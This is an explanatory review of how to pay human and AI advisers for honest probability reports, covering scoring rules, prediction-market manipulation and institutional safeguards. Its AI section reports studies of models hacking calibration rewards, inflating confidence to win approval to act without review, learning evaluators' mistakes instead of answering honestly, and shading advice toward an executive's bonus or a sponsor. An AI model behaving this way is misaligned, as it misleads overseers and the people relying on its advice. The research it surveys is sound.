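Students who saw the chances of winning for every report they considered misreported more often than students who saw no figures, and their errors leaned toward 0.5. In another version, students saw only the chances they had earned, after each round. They began with as few false reports as the students who saw no figures and ended with as many as those who saw the figures for every report. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning removed the lean toward 0.5, but false reports remained common. When the researchers offered some students the same pairs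 of chances without asking for a probability, most didn't choose the pair with the best overall chance.

The likely reason is that misreporting costs so little. If the probability of red is 0.8, a student who reports it honestly wins 96% of the time when the urn is red and 36% of the time when it is blue, or 84% overall. If she reports 0.7, she wins 91% and 51% of the time, or 83% overall. A student who dislikes the 36% chance can therefore raise it to 51% at an average cost of eight cents (1% of $8).

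An expert under the city's full-range payments faces the same choice on a larger scale. If she believes 0.8 and says so, she gets $120,000 if the flood comes and $45,000 if it doesn't. If she reports 0.7 instead, she gets $113,750 or $63,750, which is $1,250 less on average. If all 20 experts did this, the city would spend $10 million too little, even though none of them had a stake in the barriers. It is unclear whether professionals would make this mistake when it costs them $1,250 instead of eight cents.

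The bias can be large enough to change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which men were more overconfident than women, which helped explain why more men chose to compete. They got the same result when participants saw no figures on the incentives, but the gap in reported confidence disappeared when participants saw the figures.

None of these students had a stake in a decision, so the experiment doesn't show how people weigh accuracy pay against such a stake. It tests a more basic assumption, that advisers without a stake report truthfully under a strictly proper rule. If a city told its experts only that honesty pays best and kept the formula secret, the benefit might not last. Among students who got feedback, the benefit of not knowing the formula disappeared within ten rounds, and an expert who owns part of a building firm has more reason than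 a student to work out what a small lie would cost her.

### Pushing the price in a prediction market

A city could also take its probability from a prediction market. Traders don't have to understand a scoring rule, and anyone who notices a distorted price can profit by correcting it. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) tests how well this correction works.

The researchers used 817 markets on Manifold, a website where people bet on a wide range of questions and, at the time, could donate their winnings to charity. In each market, they randomly chose to bet enough on "yes" to raise the price by five percentage points, bet enough on "no" to lower it by five, or do nothing. They recorded the prices every hour for 30 days and again after 60 days.

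After 60 days, prices were still higher than they would otherwise have been where the researchers had bet on "yes", and lower where they had bet on "no". Other traders had undone part of the change, most quickly in the first week. They undid more of it in markets with many traders or a lot of activity, and where another site ran a market on the same question. The researchers found broadly similar results when they repeated the experiment in markets where traders could exchange the currency for dollars.

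An earlier experiment, which Colin Camerer published in 1998, was more reassuring. He bet on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled the bets about 12 minutes later, and their effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that racetrack bettors may agree more than Manifold traders do on what the odds should be. On Manifold, a trader who sees the price rise may conclude that somebody has new information and raise her own estimate. A five-point rise is also small enough to look plausible, while a very large one might not be.

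Small price changes also cost little to produce. Manifold uses an automatic market maker, which holds y "yes" shares and n "no" shares and sets the price of "yes" at n/(n + y). Each share pays one dollar if its answer is right. When a trader spends x dollars on "yes", the market maker adds x shares of each kind to its holdings, then gives her "yes" shares until the product of the two holdings returns to its old value.

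Suppose the market maker holds 100 "yes" shares and 100 "no" shares, so the price is 50%. A trader can raise the price to 55% by paying $10.55 for about 20.1 "yes" shares. If the true probability is 50%, these shares are worth $10.05, and she loses 50 cents on average. If she raised the price to 60%, she would lose about $2.06 on average, roughly four times as much. As under the quadratic rule, the average loss grows roughly with the square of the distortion.

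If the city used this price in its formula, a rise of five points would add $5 million to the spending and $250,000 to the building firm's profit. For the firm to lose as much on its bets as it gained, the market maker would have to hold about 50 million shares of each kind, at a cost of about $50 million. Even then, the firm could profit by raising the price by less than five points. The calculation leaves out the other traders, who would reverse part of the rise, and would presumably do so faster with so much money available.

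Rasooly and Rozzi placed their bets at random, and no decision depended on the prices. Their results therefore show how well a market resists a single attempt to move its price, but not how often people with a stake in a decision would try to move it or how hard they would keep trying.

Markets also differ from the budget model because traders see the price before they act, while the city's experts report without seeing each other's answers. If the experts could read each other's reports before submitting their own, some might correct a colleague's exaggeration, but the Manifold results suggest that others would mistake it for information and move their own reports partway toward it.

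## AI systems as the advisers

The advisers so far have been people, and the city could influence them with money. An AI system has no bank account, so something else has to play the part of the payment. What that is depends on whether the system gives the advice itself or helps a human adviser to give it:

| Adviser | Payment | Budget | Stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI system in training | Reward from a scoring rule | The weight of accuracy among all rewards | Any other reward that depends on the report |
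| AI system in use | Fees or liability for its provider | What accuracy is worth to the provider | The provider's sales, the operator's instructions, or a goal learned in training |
| Person with AI help | Fees for accuracy | The city's money | Shares or land, as before |

The *provider* is the company that trains the system, and the *operator* is the business that builds a product on it and writes its standing instructions.

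The budget constraint changes most when the advisers are AI systems. A reward in training is only a number, so the developer can make the reward for accuracy as large as she likes. But its effect depends on its size relative to everything else she rewards, so multiplying every reward by ten changes nothing. She also needs questions with known answers, which can be scarce.

### Reward as payment

Developers train language models, the kind of AI system behind chat assistants, partly by *reinforcement learning*. They score a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If a question has a known answer, the score is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

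Like the city's first payment rule, this score rewards false certainty. A model scores highest by always giving the more likely answer, so training pushes its probabilities toward 0 and 1. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that this reward isn't a proper scoring rule and predicts that it will produce overconfident models.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a proper scoring rule to the reward. The model writes an answer and also states how confident it is. With the quadratic score, the reward is

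o − (r − o)²,

where r is the stated confidence and o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Since o² = o, this equals 2·r·o − r². Apart from a constant and a scale factor, it is the share rule that paid the bridge adviser for her recommended design, so the model does best by giving the likeliest answer and stating its true chance of being right. As *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains, this works for a particular class of proper scoring rules.

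The correctness term has to be large enough that the model can't raise its reward by giving worse answers. If the developer halves it, an answer with a 0.4 chance of being right earns 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.24 = −0.04 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a perfectly calibrated confidence of zero earns 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies a wider family of such rewards and shows that this "confidence reward hacking" also occurs on practical datasets.

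Training can also handle outcomes that depend on the decision. Suppose a system routes messages to departments, and the developer sees only whether the chosen department was the right one. *Narrow Decision Models* describes a method that picks a department at random according to the system's probabilities. The system then receives a reward of 1 minus the chosen department's probability if the choice was right, or a penalty equal to that probability if it was wrong. On average, this moves the system in the same direction as the quadratic score would. The lottery that was too expensive for bridges is practical here, because sending a practice message to the wrong department harms nobody.

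### Confidence that earns permission to act

These rewards don't depend on what anybody does with the model's report. But suppose a company lets an AI system change its software without human review only if the system reports at least a 0.8 chance that the change will work. If the developer also rewards the system for completed work, its total reward depends on whether it is allowed to make the change.

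Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse this case. The system's payoff is a weight w_C times its quadratic score, plus a weight w_A times the value of the task, R, if it gets approval. A system that believes 0.6 and reports 0.8 loses 0.2² × w_C, so it inflates its report whenever

w_A × R > 0.04 × w_C.

A bonus worth just over 4% of the weight on calibration is therefore enough. If the chance of approval rises smoothly with the report, the system inflates its report by about w_A × R/(2w_C) times the slope of that rise. The budget model gives the same result, with the stake in place of w_A and the budget in place of w_C.

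Lovén and colleagues call the result a *trilemma* because the system can do only two of three things: choose the most useful action, report its confidence correctly, and always act without asking for approval. If some useful actions have less than a 0.8 chance of working, a system that reports correctly must either wait for approval before taking them or stick to safer, less useful actions.

The company can still get the decisions it wants if it knows the size of the bonus. Suppose w_A × R is 1% of w_C. The company then requires a report of at least 0.9, instead of 0.8, before approving a change. A system that believes 0.8 or more gains by meeting this threshold, while one that believes less does not. Some of the reports are false, but the company approves exactly the changes it would have approved knowing the true beliefs, so there is no manipulation as the budget model defines it. This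 stops working if R varies between tasks. It also stops working if the bonus exceeds 4% of w_C, because some systems that believe less than 0.8 will then claim certainty.

Lovén and colleagues propose two other remedies. The company can fix in advance which tasks the system may do alone and pass the rest to someone competent, but it must be able to enforce this. The company can also get the confidence report from a separate critic whose training includes no reward for getting approval. The critic must be as well informed as the system that acts. If the critic's errors are of size σ, the share of tasks it wrongly approves grows in proportion to σ, while its calibration score falls only in proportion to σ². A critic with a good score may therefore still let through too many bad changes.

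The researchers tested the argument on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, with 100 questions on arithmetic, facts and programming. For each question they generated up to 32 answers, calculated each answer's confidence from the probabilities the model gave its words, and kept the answer with the highest payoff. Without a bonus for passing the threshold, choosing the best of 32 answers cut the quadratic error by 50% compared with taking a single answer. With the largest bonus, the error was 41% higher than with no bonus. At a threshold of 0.7, 66% of the selected answers to hard questions had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% when the researchers took a single answer. Two other open models gave similar results.

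The experiment is close to a mere illustration of the algebra, since the researchers wrote the payoff into the selection rule and used the correct answers to calculate it. It doesn't show that a model trained on this payoff would learn to inflate its confidence, and the theory leaves some doubt about that. With a sharp threshold, slightly raising an honest report only lowers the score, so training that tries only small changes can leave the report honest, while training that tries a wide range of reports will find the bonus.

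### Questions that nobody can score

People also want to ask AI systems questions whose answers they can't check themselves. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) ask when rewarding true answers produces honest ones. They call an answer true if it matches the facts, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the system's own picture of the world.

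If an AI system is capable enough and has enough information, its best guess is always right, so its honest answers are also the true ones. Rewarding truth might therefore produce honesty, but a developer can reward only what an evaluator *judges* to be true.

Suppose a software engineer labels programs as correct or faulty, and a developer rewards an AI system for matching the labels. One system might learn to predict whether a program is correct, and another might learn to predict what the engineer will say. If the engineer labels every training program correctly, both earn the same reward. They give different answers only when a program contains a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is when the developer most needs an honest answer.

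Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the system can learn their pattern, every system that does as well as possible both in training and under changed conditions predicts the evaluator's judgments instead of being honest. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce such a system, though they don't estimate how likely this is. This second result covers only training methods that don't distinguish between equally capable systems, so a method that examined the system's inner workings might do better.

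Larger rewards don't help here. If a city's inspectors regularly blame storms for damage that blocked drains caused, a higher reward for matching their reports only gives the system more reason to learn their mistake. The system can match the reports by predicting them, without having to influence the inspectors as an adviser does in Della Penna's work on corrupted verdicts.

### Where an AI system's stake comes from

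*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) measures how eight language models respond to a stake, using a classic problem from game theory. The model sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action. The receiver does best by matching the number, but the model is instructed that its own payoff is highest if the action exceeds the number by b. The message doesn't directly affect the model's payoff, so in the budget model's terms there is a stake but no accuracy payment.

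Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that when both sides understand the game, the sender can convey only vague information. If the sender stated a precise figure, the receiver would subtract b from it, and the sender would then want to add more than b. When b is 0.12, the receiver learns only whether the number is above or below 0.26, even in the most informative equilibrium.

The language models were much more precise. They usually stated the number plus b, and when b was 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full information), their messages scored between 0.82 and 0.96, while the equilibrium messages would have scored between 0.18 and 0.53. These figures leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which often ignored the required format. Telling the models to be honest, or to maximize their payoff, made almost no difference.

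Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the models reveal too much, because a receiver who has seen enough past messages can subtract b and recover the exact number. But adding b is also the best strategy against a receiver who believes every message. If 20 copies of such a model advised the city and each added 0.12 to its belief, the city would overspend by $12 million under its formula. This assumes that no belief is above 0.88, since a report cannot exceed 1. The title *Truthful AI Advisors* therefore fits the results only if somebody corrects the reports for the exaggeration.

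Some of the models were also capable of being vague. When the researchers told them how many intervals the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, gave a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages. The other four almost never did. Vagueness usually lowered the sender's payoff in this experiment, so the results don't show what the models would do if it raised the payoff.

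In other studies, the person or business the model works for has a stake in the advice. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) examines the business advice leading models give when it affects the bonus of the executive they report to. In one trial, a company was $30,000 short of the operating income that would earn its chief executive a $250,000 bonus, and cancelling a research programme would save $75,000. The model worked out in its reasoning that the cancellation would secure the bonus, and then wrote that its assessment had to be objective. The study notes that models can also openly cite the bonus as a business reason for their recommendation. Because the model earns nothing, a register of the adviser's own interests would not show the executive's stake.

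An operator can also instruct an assistant to favour sponsored products. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on such recommendations with twelve models. A user prompt of 30 tokens (roughly 20 words) removed the effect in every model, although the study makes an exception for harmful sponsored products. A human adviser who owns shares still has that stake after a client asks for a table, but when the stake is an instruction, another instruction may be a cheaper remedy than a payment, at least until operators adapt their instructions.

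An assistant can favour a sponsor without giving a false report. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that asks mainly about the feature on which the sponsored product is best. A buyer who cares most about battery life might truthfully answer questions about cameras and end up with the phone that has the best camera. The recommendation follows honestly from what the assistant has learned, so no scoring rule would penalize it. The study demonstrates this with synthetic shoppers and does not estimate how much real ones lose.

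### How well the budget model carries over

The budget model assumes that advisers care only about expected totals. This assumption fits a training process better than it fits a hydrologist, because training raises average reward whether or not the system understands the scoring rule. The confusion that Danz and colleagues found among students is therefore less of a worry. A developer can also penalize a bad forecast with a negative reward, so she doesn't need deposits.

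AI systems can also answer far more questions than human experts. Suppose a system exaggerates by 0.1 on a certain kind of question. By a formula that Lovén and colleagues use, about 600 questions with known outcomes are enough to detect this with an error rate of 5% in either direction. The city could then subtract the exaggeration, which it can't do with an expert it consults once. The correction would stop working if the provider changed the system, or if the system behaved differently on test questions.

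The main difficulty is that an AI system is no longer rewarded for its answers once its training is finished. An expert who expects a cheque in five years has a reason to be accurate about this flood, but a language model answers as its training and instructions lead it to. Rewarding it for accuracy on earlier questions doesn't guarantee an accurate answer to a question that won't be used for training. If training has also given the system a goal of its own, the city doesn't know how large a reward for accuracy would outweigh that goal, or whether promising a reward would have any effect.

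A modified version of the cheap-talk experiment could test part of this. Suppose the instructions also subtracted k times the square of the misreport from the model's payoff. Against a receiver who takes the message literally, the best exaggeration would be

b/(1 + k).

With k = 1, the models should therefore add half as much as before. If they still added the full b, promised payments would look like a poor way to control them. Hasani Balyani and colleagues attached no payments to the messages, so we can't tell from their results which the models would do.

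The city could also pay the provider for accuracy. The budget model fits a provider well, because it is a business that responds to money, but it makes one system for many customers. Suppose it can earn commissions by exaggerating to a thousand customers, and only the city pays for accuracy. A given exaggeration then earns the provider a thousand times what it would earn from the city alone, while reducing its accuracy pay by the same amount as before. Under the quadratic rule, the most profitable exaggeration is therefore a thousand times larger, up to the maximum the scale allows. Liability toward every customer would make the provider's losses grow with its gains, if somebody could prove the exaggeration. Alternatively, the city could run its own copy of the system and control its instructions.

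### Consulting several models

Adding advisers reduces manipulation only if their total stake in the decision stays fixed, and each added copy of an AI system increases that total. Copies also make bribery easier. A building firm that wants to influence 20 human experts has to approach each one separately and risk exposure each time, but it can influence 20 copies through a single deal with their operator.

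Different models from different companies may have different stakes, but they often make the same sincere mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. If all advisers are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the average of n reports is as accurate as that of

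n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent advisers:

| Number of advisers | Independent equivalent at ρ = 0.2 | Independent equivalent at ρ = 0.77 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 1.3 |

The figure of 0.77 may exaggerate the problem. If an error is the gap between a forecast and what happened, two perfect forecasters who both say 0.7 always make the same error, although neither has misjudged anything. Questions with a fixed right answer avoid this difficulty. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't show which one.

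Using better models doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar among models from the same company or with the same basic design, but also among more accurate models, even those from different companies. Retraining one model with a different random starting point helps very little. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two versions of a model that judged other models' answers had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second version helped only about a tenth as much as adding an independent judge would.

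Some evidence is more encouraging. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 everyday calculations. The correlations between models in which problems they solved ranged from 0.38 to 0.65, low enough for a well-chosen combination to help. But a model's maker is a poor guide to which models to combine. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a large Qwen model's errors were more similar to those of a Gemma judge than to those of a smaller Qwen model. Replacing one judge's verdict with another's helped most, by 10 percentage points, when their errors were least similar, but the study compared only six such arrangements.

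A city should therefore choose its models by how they performed on past questions. It also has to test separately whether their answers change when a decision depends on them, because two models with unrelated errors may both follow instructions from the same building firm. For example, it could ask each model about floods with and without mentioning that the answer will determine a contract, and compare the reports.

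### Human advisers who use AI

A human expert can also ask an AI system for the probability and copy its answer. If all 20 experts copy the same system, the city pays 20 people for one opinion.

Accuracy payments do little to prevent this when the AI system is usually right. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study people who check labels that an AI system has suggested. Suppose a worker who puts in effort e catches an AI error with probability e, and the effort costs her e²/2 dollars. The AI system is wrong with probability p, and she earns R dollars for each correct label. Her expected total is

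R × (1 − p × (1 − e)) − e²/2,

and her best effort is R × p. To make her catch half of the errors, the employer has to pay $5 per correct label if the AI system is wrong 10% of the time, $50 if it is wrong 1% of the time and $500 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. The effort itself costs her only 12.5 cents.

Yin and colleagues prove that if the payment is linear in the number of correct answers and the worker doesn't mind risk, the payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. More complex payments for accuracy can at best grow more slowly, but they still rise without limit as the AI system improves.

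Their solution is for the employer to make the AI system give wrong answers on a small share of the tasks and pay the worker a bonus for each one she corrects. With these planted errors in 5% of tasks and a bonus of $10, her best effort is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, however accurate the AI system usually is. The bonuses cost an average of 25 cents per task. Since the audits and the labels come out of the same budget, Yin and colleagues choose the share of planted errors together with the tasks most worth labelling.

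Planting errors would suit a lender whose staff review hundreds of AI-assisted credit reports. It is hard to do with the city's flood forecast, because there is only one five-year question and no others to hide a test among. The city could test experts on past storms, but they might recognise them. Planted errors also reward experts for checking carefully without removing their financial interest in the decision. An expert who owns part of a building firm may notice that the AI system has overestimated a flood and leave the error uncorrected, if the extra spending is worth more to her than her chance of a bonus.

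The principal may also consult an AI system without telling the adviser. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) shows that this can lead even an adviser who wants the right decision to misreport. Suppose a city official starts with an estimate of 0.40 and gives it the same weight as the expert's report. Half the time, he also asks his personal AI assistant and gives its answer as much weight as the other two combined. The expert believes 0.40 and expects the assistant's estimate to be 0.30.

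If she reports 0.40, the official ends up at 0.40 without the assistant and at 0.35 with it. If she reports 0.44, the official ends up at 0.42 or 0.36, which reduces the expected squared error by 20%. Under the full-range payments from earlier, this misreport would cost her $200 in expected pay, so paying for accuracy discourages an exaggeration that would improve the decision.

The problem arises because the adviser doesn't know whether the official will consult the assistant. If he always consulted it, or never did, she could choose a report that led him to exactly 0.40. With the weights in this example, her remaining error is largest when he consults it two thirds of the time. The simplest solution is for the official to show her the assistant's answer and combine it with her report using a published formula. She could then report honestly and leave the weighting to the formula.

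Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an online forecasting game in which 69 participants acted as city managers and received advice the researchers had written beforehand. When participants saw recommendations from both an official AI system and a personal assistant, they used both but kept about a third of the weight on their own first estimate. Shifting the official advice to offset the personal assistant's error reduced the average error of the final forecasts but didn't eliminate it.

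### Advice that changes the decision rule

The city in the budget model announces its formula first, then applies it mechanically to the reports. But an official who discusses the flood with an AI assistant may change the formula as a result. Suppose the assistant honestly reports 0.40, but also persuades him that the city has undervalued the homes at risk and should spend $150 million per unit of probability instead of $100 million. Spending rises from $70 million to $90 million, and the assistant still gets a perfect accuracy score.

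The extra $20 million is manipulation if the original formula still represents what the city wants, but not if the city has sincerely changed its mind. We can't use the budget model to determine which has happened, because it takes the target decision function as given. The assistant may also be right about the homes. *Selective Elicitation* cites a randomized experiment in which an AI system's persuasion changed people's choices of sponsored products, so an adviser with a commercial stake can influence decisions through argument as well as through false probabilities.

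A city can protect its decision formula by settling the formula before it asks an AI system for advice and accepting only a number in reply. The city then loses the reasons behind the number, but it could collect them separately and let people who haven't spoken to the AI system decide whether those reasons justify a new formula for the next decision.

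## Where public bodies and firms differ from the model

The city in the flood example publishes a formula, applies it to whatever the experts report, and uses a second formula to pay them five years later. Real institutions usually keep control of the final decision instead, pay advisers for their time, and deal with advisers who know each other and hope to be hired again. Some of these differences make accuracy payments harder to use, and others give an institution ways to get honest advice without those payments.

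### Keeping discretion

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes advice from committees that hold public hearings and make recommendations. *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee*, a rule published on FindLaw, gives the agency's head, the Commissioner, "sole discretion concerning action to be taken" on anything a committee considers. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, one ground for calling a hearing is that the Commissioner thinks it would serve the public interest. A committee member therefore can't know how much her opinion will count.

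This matters because manipulation in the budget model grows with the square of the decision's slope, so the city can't work out how much to pay its experts unless it can predict how strongly its officials will respond. Suppose it publishes a formula with a slope of 100, but its officials respond twice as strongly in practice. Experts who have noticed this cause four times as much manipulation. If a building firm offers bribes as a share of all spending, the budget needed to keep it away rises from $2.5 million to $10 million.

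Giving officials discretion does make it harder to bribe experts whose reports are secret. If officials often depart from the formula by a few million dollars, the builder can no longer tell from the spending whether all 20 experts reported certainty. But the builder can now try to influence the officials instead, because they are no longer bound by the formula.

### Rules against paying by result

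Courts rely heavily on paid advisers and are suspicious of paying them by result. Under the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Guidance for the instruction of experts in civil claims* (2014), an expert witness's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to the person paying her. She normally charges a daily or hourly rate, or a fixed fee. The guidance suggests testing her independence by asking whether she would express the same opinion if the other side had given her the same instructions.

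In *Working on a 'no win – no fee' basis*, an article for the Expert Witness Institute, the psychiatrist Keith Rix quotes a letter from solicitors who want experts to waive their fees when the client loses and charge "slightly more" to make up for it. The guidance strongly discourages fees that depend on the outcome of the case or the nature of the evidence. Its stricter 2005 predecessor said that such fees "must not be offered or accepted", as the law firm CMS notes in *New Guidance for Instructing Experts in Civil Claims*.

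A no-win-no-fee arrangement gives the expert a stake in the decision. Suppose she charges £3,000 and collects it only if her client wins. A report that raises the client's chance of winning from 50% to 60% raises her expected fee by £300, whether or not the report is correct. An accuracy payment would depend on what later turned out to be true, so the courts' main objection doesn't apply to it. But a scoring rule pays different amounts for different opinions, so a court might well treat it as a fee that depends on the nature of the evidence. Accuracy would also be hard to score in many trials, because the best available guide to the truth is the verdict, which the expert has helped to bring about.

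The courts instead rely partly on a signed declaration in each report that its opinions are the expert's "true and complete professional opinions". This could work against small exaggerations, where accuracy pay is weakest, because signing a false declaration may trouble an honest person as much for a small exaggeration as for a large one. The flood expert with shares, who gains at most $150 by misreporting, might then tell the truth. But a declaration doesn't restrain an expert who doesn't mind signing a false one, while accuracy pay limits exaggeration by both kinds of expert.

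### Interests without a price

To choose its budget, the city needs an upper limit on the experts' total stake. Shares and land have market prices, but political convictions, career prospects and hopes of future contracts don't. Asking advisers about their politics may not help. Migrow, Park and Squintani point out in *The Choice of Political Advisors* (2025) that unelected advisers often keep their political leanings confidential because this makes their advice more credible.

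Such interests also needn't be proportional to the decision. In the model by Migrow and colleagues, an adviser wants the decision to differ from the leader's ideal by a certain amount, and dislikes going further as much as falling short. Suppose one of the city's experts thinks it should spend $10 million more than its formula allows, and her dissatisfaction is equivalent to losing $50 times the square of the remaining gap in millions. Closing the first million of the gap is worth $950 to her, and closing the last is worth $50.

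If she is the only expert with this view, she adds about 0.058 to her report under the original payments, almost the same as the shareholder's 0.06. If all 20 experts share the view, each adds only 0.0375, and the city overspends by $3.75 million, compared with $6 million for 20 shareholders. The gap is wider without accuracy payments. If honest advice would lead the city to spend $70 million, the 20 shareholders would push spending to $130 million, while the experts who want $10 million more would push it only to $80 million. The budget model therefore overstates the danger from advisers who have a specific policy in mind.

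The model underestimates the danger from interests that depend on a threshold. Suppose an engineer on the panel will get work worth $10,000 if spending reaches $75 million, and nothing otherwise. She is willing to add up to 0.49 to her report, which raises spending by $2.45 million, so she can push spending to $75 million whenever honest advice would leave it no more than $2.45 million short. If honest advice would leave it one dollar short, that dollar is worth $10,000 to her, so no limit on the stake *per dollar* covers such a case. The city uses a smooth formula but still faces some of the problems of a yes-or-no decision, because the engineer's private payoff has a threshold.

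### Advisers who confer and protect their reputations

In the budget model, each expert reports once, without consulting the others. In firms, a chief executive commonly hears from the division managers before presenting a summary to the board. *Divide or Confer* (Best, Quigley and colleagues, 2025) finds that combining advice in this way can be the best arrangement available without payments. It studies advisers who share a bias toward accepting a project and each know a different part of its value. If there are few advisers and their bias is moderate, the board should let them talk privately and make a joint recommendation. The board will accept some projects it would have preferred to reject, but preventing this would mean rejecting too many good ones.

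Advisers who talk to each other can also agree on a lie more easily. In *Resilient Information Aggregation*, Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023) study advisers who all know the truth but have their own interests. If fewer than half of them can collude, the principal can follow the majority's report and doesn't need to pay them. Once half or more can collude, what the principal can achieve depends on what the advisers want. One person can open many accounts on a review website, so a majority there may be easy to fake.

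Advisers who want to be hired again have a reason to be right, but wanting a reputation for being right can conflict with candour. *Aggregation of Expert Opinions* (Gerardi, McLean and Postlewaite, 2008) cites Ottaviani and Sørensen's finding that experts who want to seem well informed generally don't reveal their information truthfully. Suppose one site in ten floods, and an expert's data points to the right answer 70% of the time. When her data points to a flood, the chance of one is still only about 21%. If her clients count how often her yes-or-no warnings are right, she does best to say "no flood", and they never learn what her data showed. Asking her for a probability and grading it with a proper scoring rule avoids this problem, as long as future clients also judge her by that score.

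### Disclosure and recusal

The simplest alternative to paying advisers for accuracy is to find out who has a stake in the outcome and exclude them. English courts don't exclude such experts automatically. In the *Factortame* case of 2002, the Court of Appeal held that an expert with an interest must disclose it as soon as possible, and that the judge should then consider what the alternatives would be if the expert's evidence were excluded. The court expected to approve experts paid on a no-win, no-fee basis only very rarely.

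The same comparison makes sense for the flood panel. Suppose the 20 experts' honest beliefs miss the true probability by independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, and one expert owns shares in the building firm. Under the original payments, she exaggerates by 0.06. The average squared error of the panel's mean is then 0.00201 if she stays and 0.00211 if she leaves, because losing her information adds more error than her exaggeration does. The city should exclude her only if she exaggerates by more than about 0.2. Without accuracy payments, she would report a probability of 1. If she believes the probability is 0.40, that exaggerates it by 0.6, and the city would do better without her. Accuracy payments can therefore let an institution keep advisers it would otherwise have to exclude.

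Recusal requires neither payments nor an observable outcome, but the city has to know who has a stake and have other experts to consult. It can also make the remaining advisers more honest. In the model by Migrow and colleagues, the leader pays no one for accuracy, and advisers report only "high" or "low". A false report shifts her decision by a fixed amount, so an adviser lies only if that amount is less than twice his bias. If the shift is larger, the decision overshoots his ideal and ends up further from it than if he had told the truth.

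Suppose the decision is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the leader and her advisers each have equally good information. If she consults one adviser, his report moves her decision by 1/4, so he is honest if his bias is at most 1/8. If she also consults an honest colleague, each report moves the decision by only 1/5, and the limit falls to 1/10. An adviser with a bias of 0.11 is therefore honest if the leader consults him alone, but lies if she also consults an honest colleague. Migrow and colleagues show that a leader may therefore do better to drop a loyal but less informed adviser, so that a better informed one stays honest. If the better informed adviser's bias grows further, she should replace him with the loyal one.

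Under the city's formula with accuracy payments, this doesn't happen, because the number of colleagues doesn't affect how much an expert exaggerates.

### Using the decision as the reward

The city could also reward honest experts by occasionally letting them have the decision they want. Gerardi and colleagues show how this can work with an example about an army commander who asks field officers whether the enemy is strong. Applied to a barrier of fixed size, their scheme has these steps:

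1. Each expert says whether the flood risk is high or low, and whether she wants the barrier.
2. The city usually follows the majority on the risk, building if it is high and not building if it is low.
3. With a small probability, ε, the city instead picks one expert at random for scrutiny. If her answer about the risk agrees with the majority, she gets the decision she wants. If it doesn't, the city decides at random.

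An expert who always wants the barrier is tempted to say "high" when her data says "low". This helps her only if the other experts are evenly split, which is unlikely if they are numerous or well informed. It hurts her if the city picks her for scrutiny, since she will probably disagree with the majority. The table shows how large ε has to be if high and low risk are equally likely, the experts err independently, the others are honest, and a random decision gives her the barrier half of the time:

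| Experts | Chance that each is right | Chance that her lie changes the majority | Smallest ε that keeps her honest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 90% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| 11 | 90% | 0.15% | 3.9% |
| 21 | 90% | 0.0006% | 0.03% |

Doubling what the barrier is worth to her doubles both the temptation and the reward, so these figures don't change. The city therefore doesn't need to know how large her stake is, and it can't run out of budget. It also doesn't need to find out whether the flood comes. These are large advantages over accuracy payments, especially when the stake is a conviction or a career.

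In return, the experts' data has to be related, so that honest experts tend to agree, and each expert has to expect the others to be honest. If all 21 want the barrier and say "high" whatever their data shows, they all pass the test and the city always builds. Gerardi and colleagues acknowledge that dishonest equilibria may exist alongside the honest one. By contrast, an expert paid for accuracy would lose money by joining in this lie.

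The city must also commit to a decision it may know to be wrong. With 11 experts, a single expert or a coin toss would determine about one decision in 25. An FDA Commissioner could hardly defend rejecting a good drug on these grounds. If an expert expects the principal to back out, the expert has no reason to be honest.

Some advisers care more about having their advice accepted than about any particular decision. Glazer and Rubinstein (1998), in *Motives and Implementation*, show that this motive can be useful. They prove that when experts care only about the public getting the right decision, every mechanism has an equilibrium in which the public doesn't get it. Under majority voting, for example, if two of three experts always vote to build, the third can't change the result, so she has no reason to vote according to her data. When each expert also wants the principal to accept her own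 recommendation, Glazer and Rubinstein can design a mechanism whose only equilibrium outcome is the best decision for the public.

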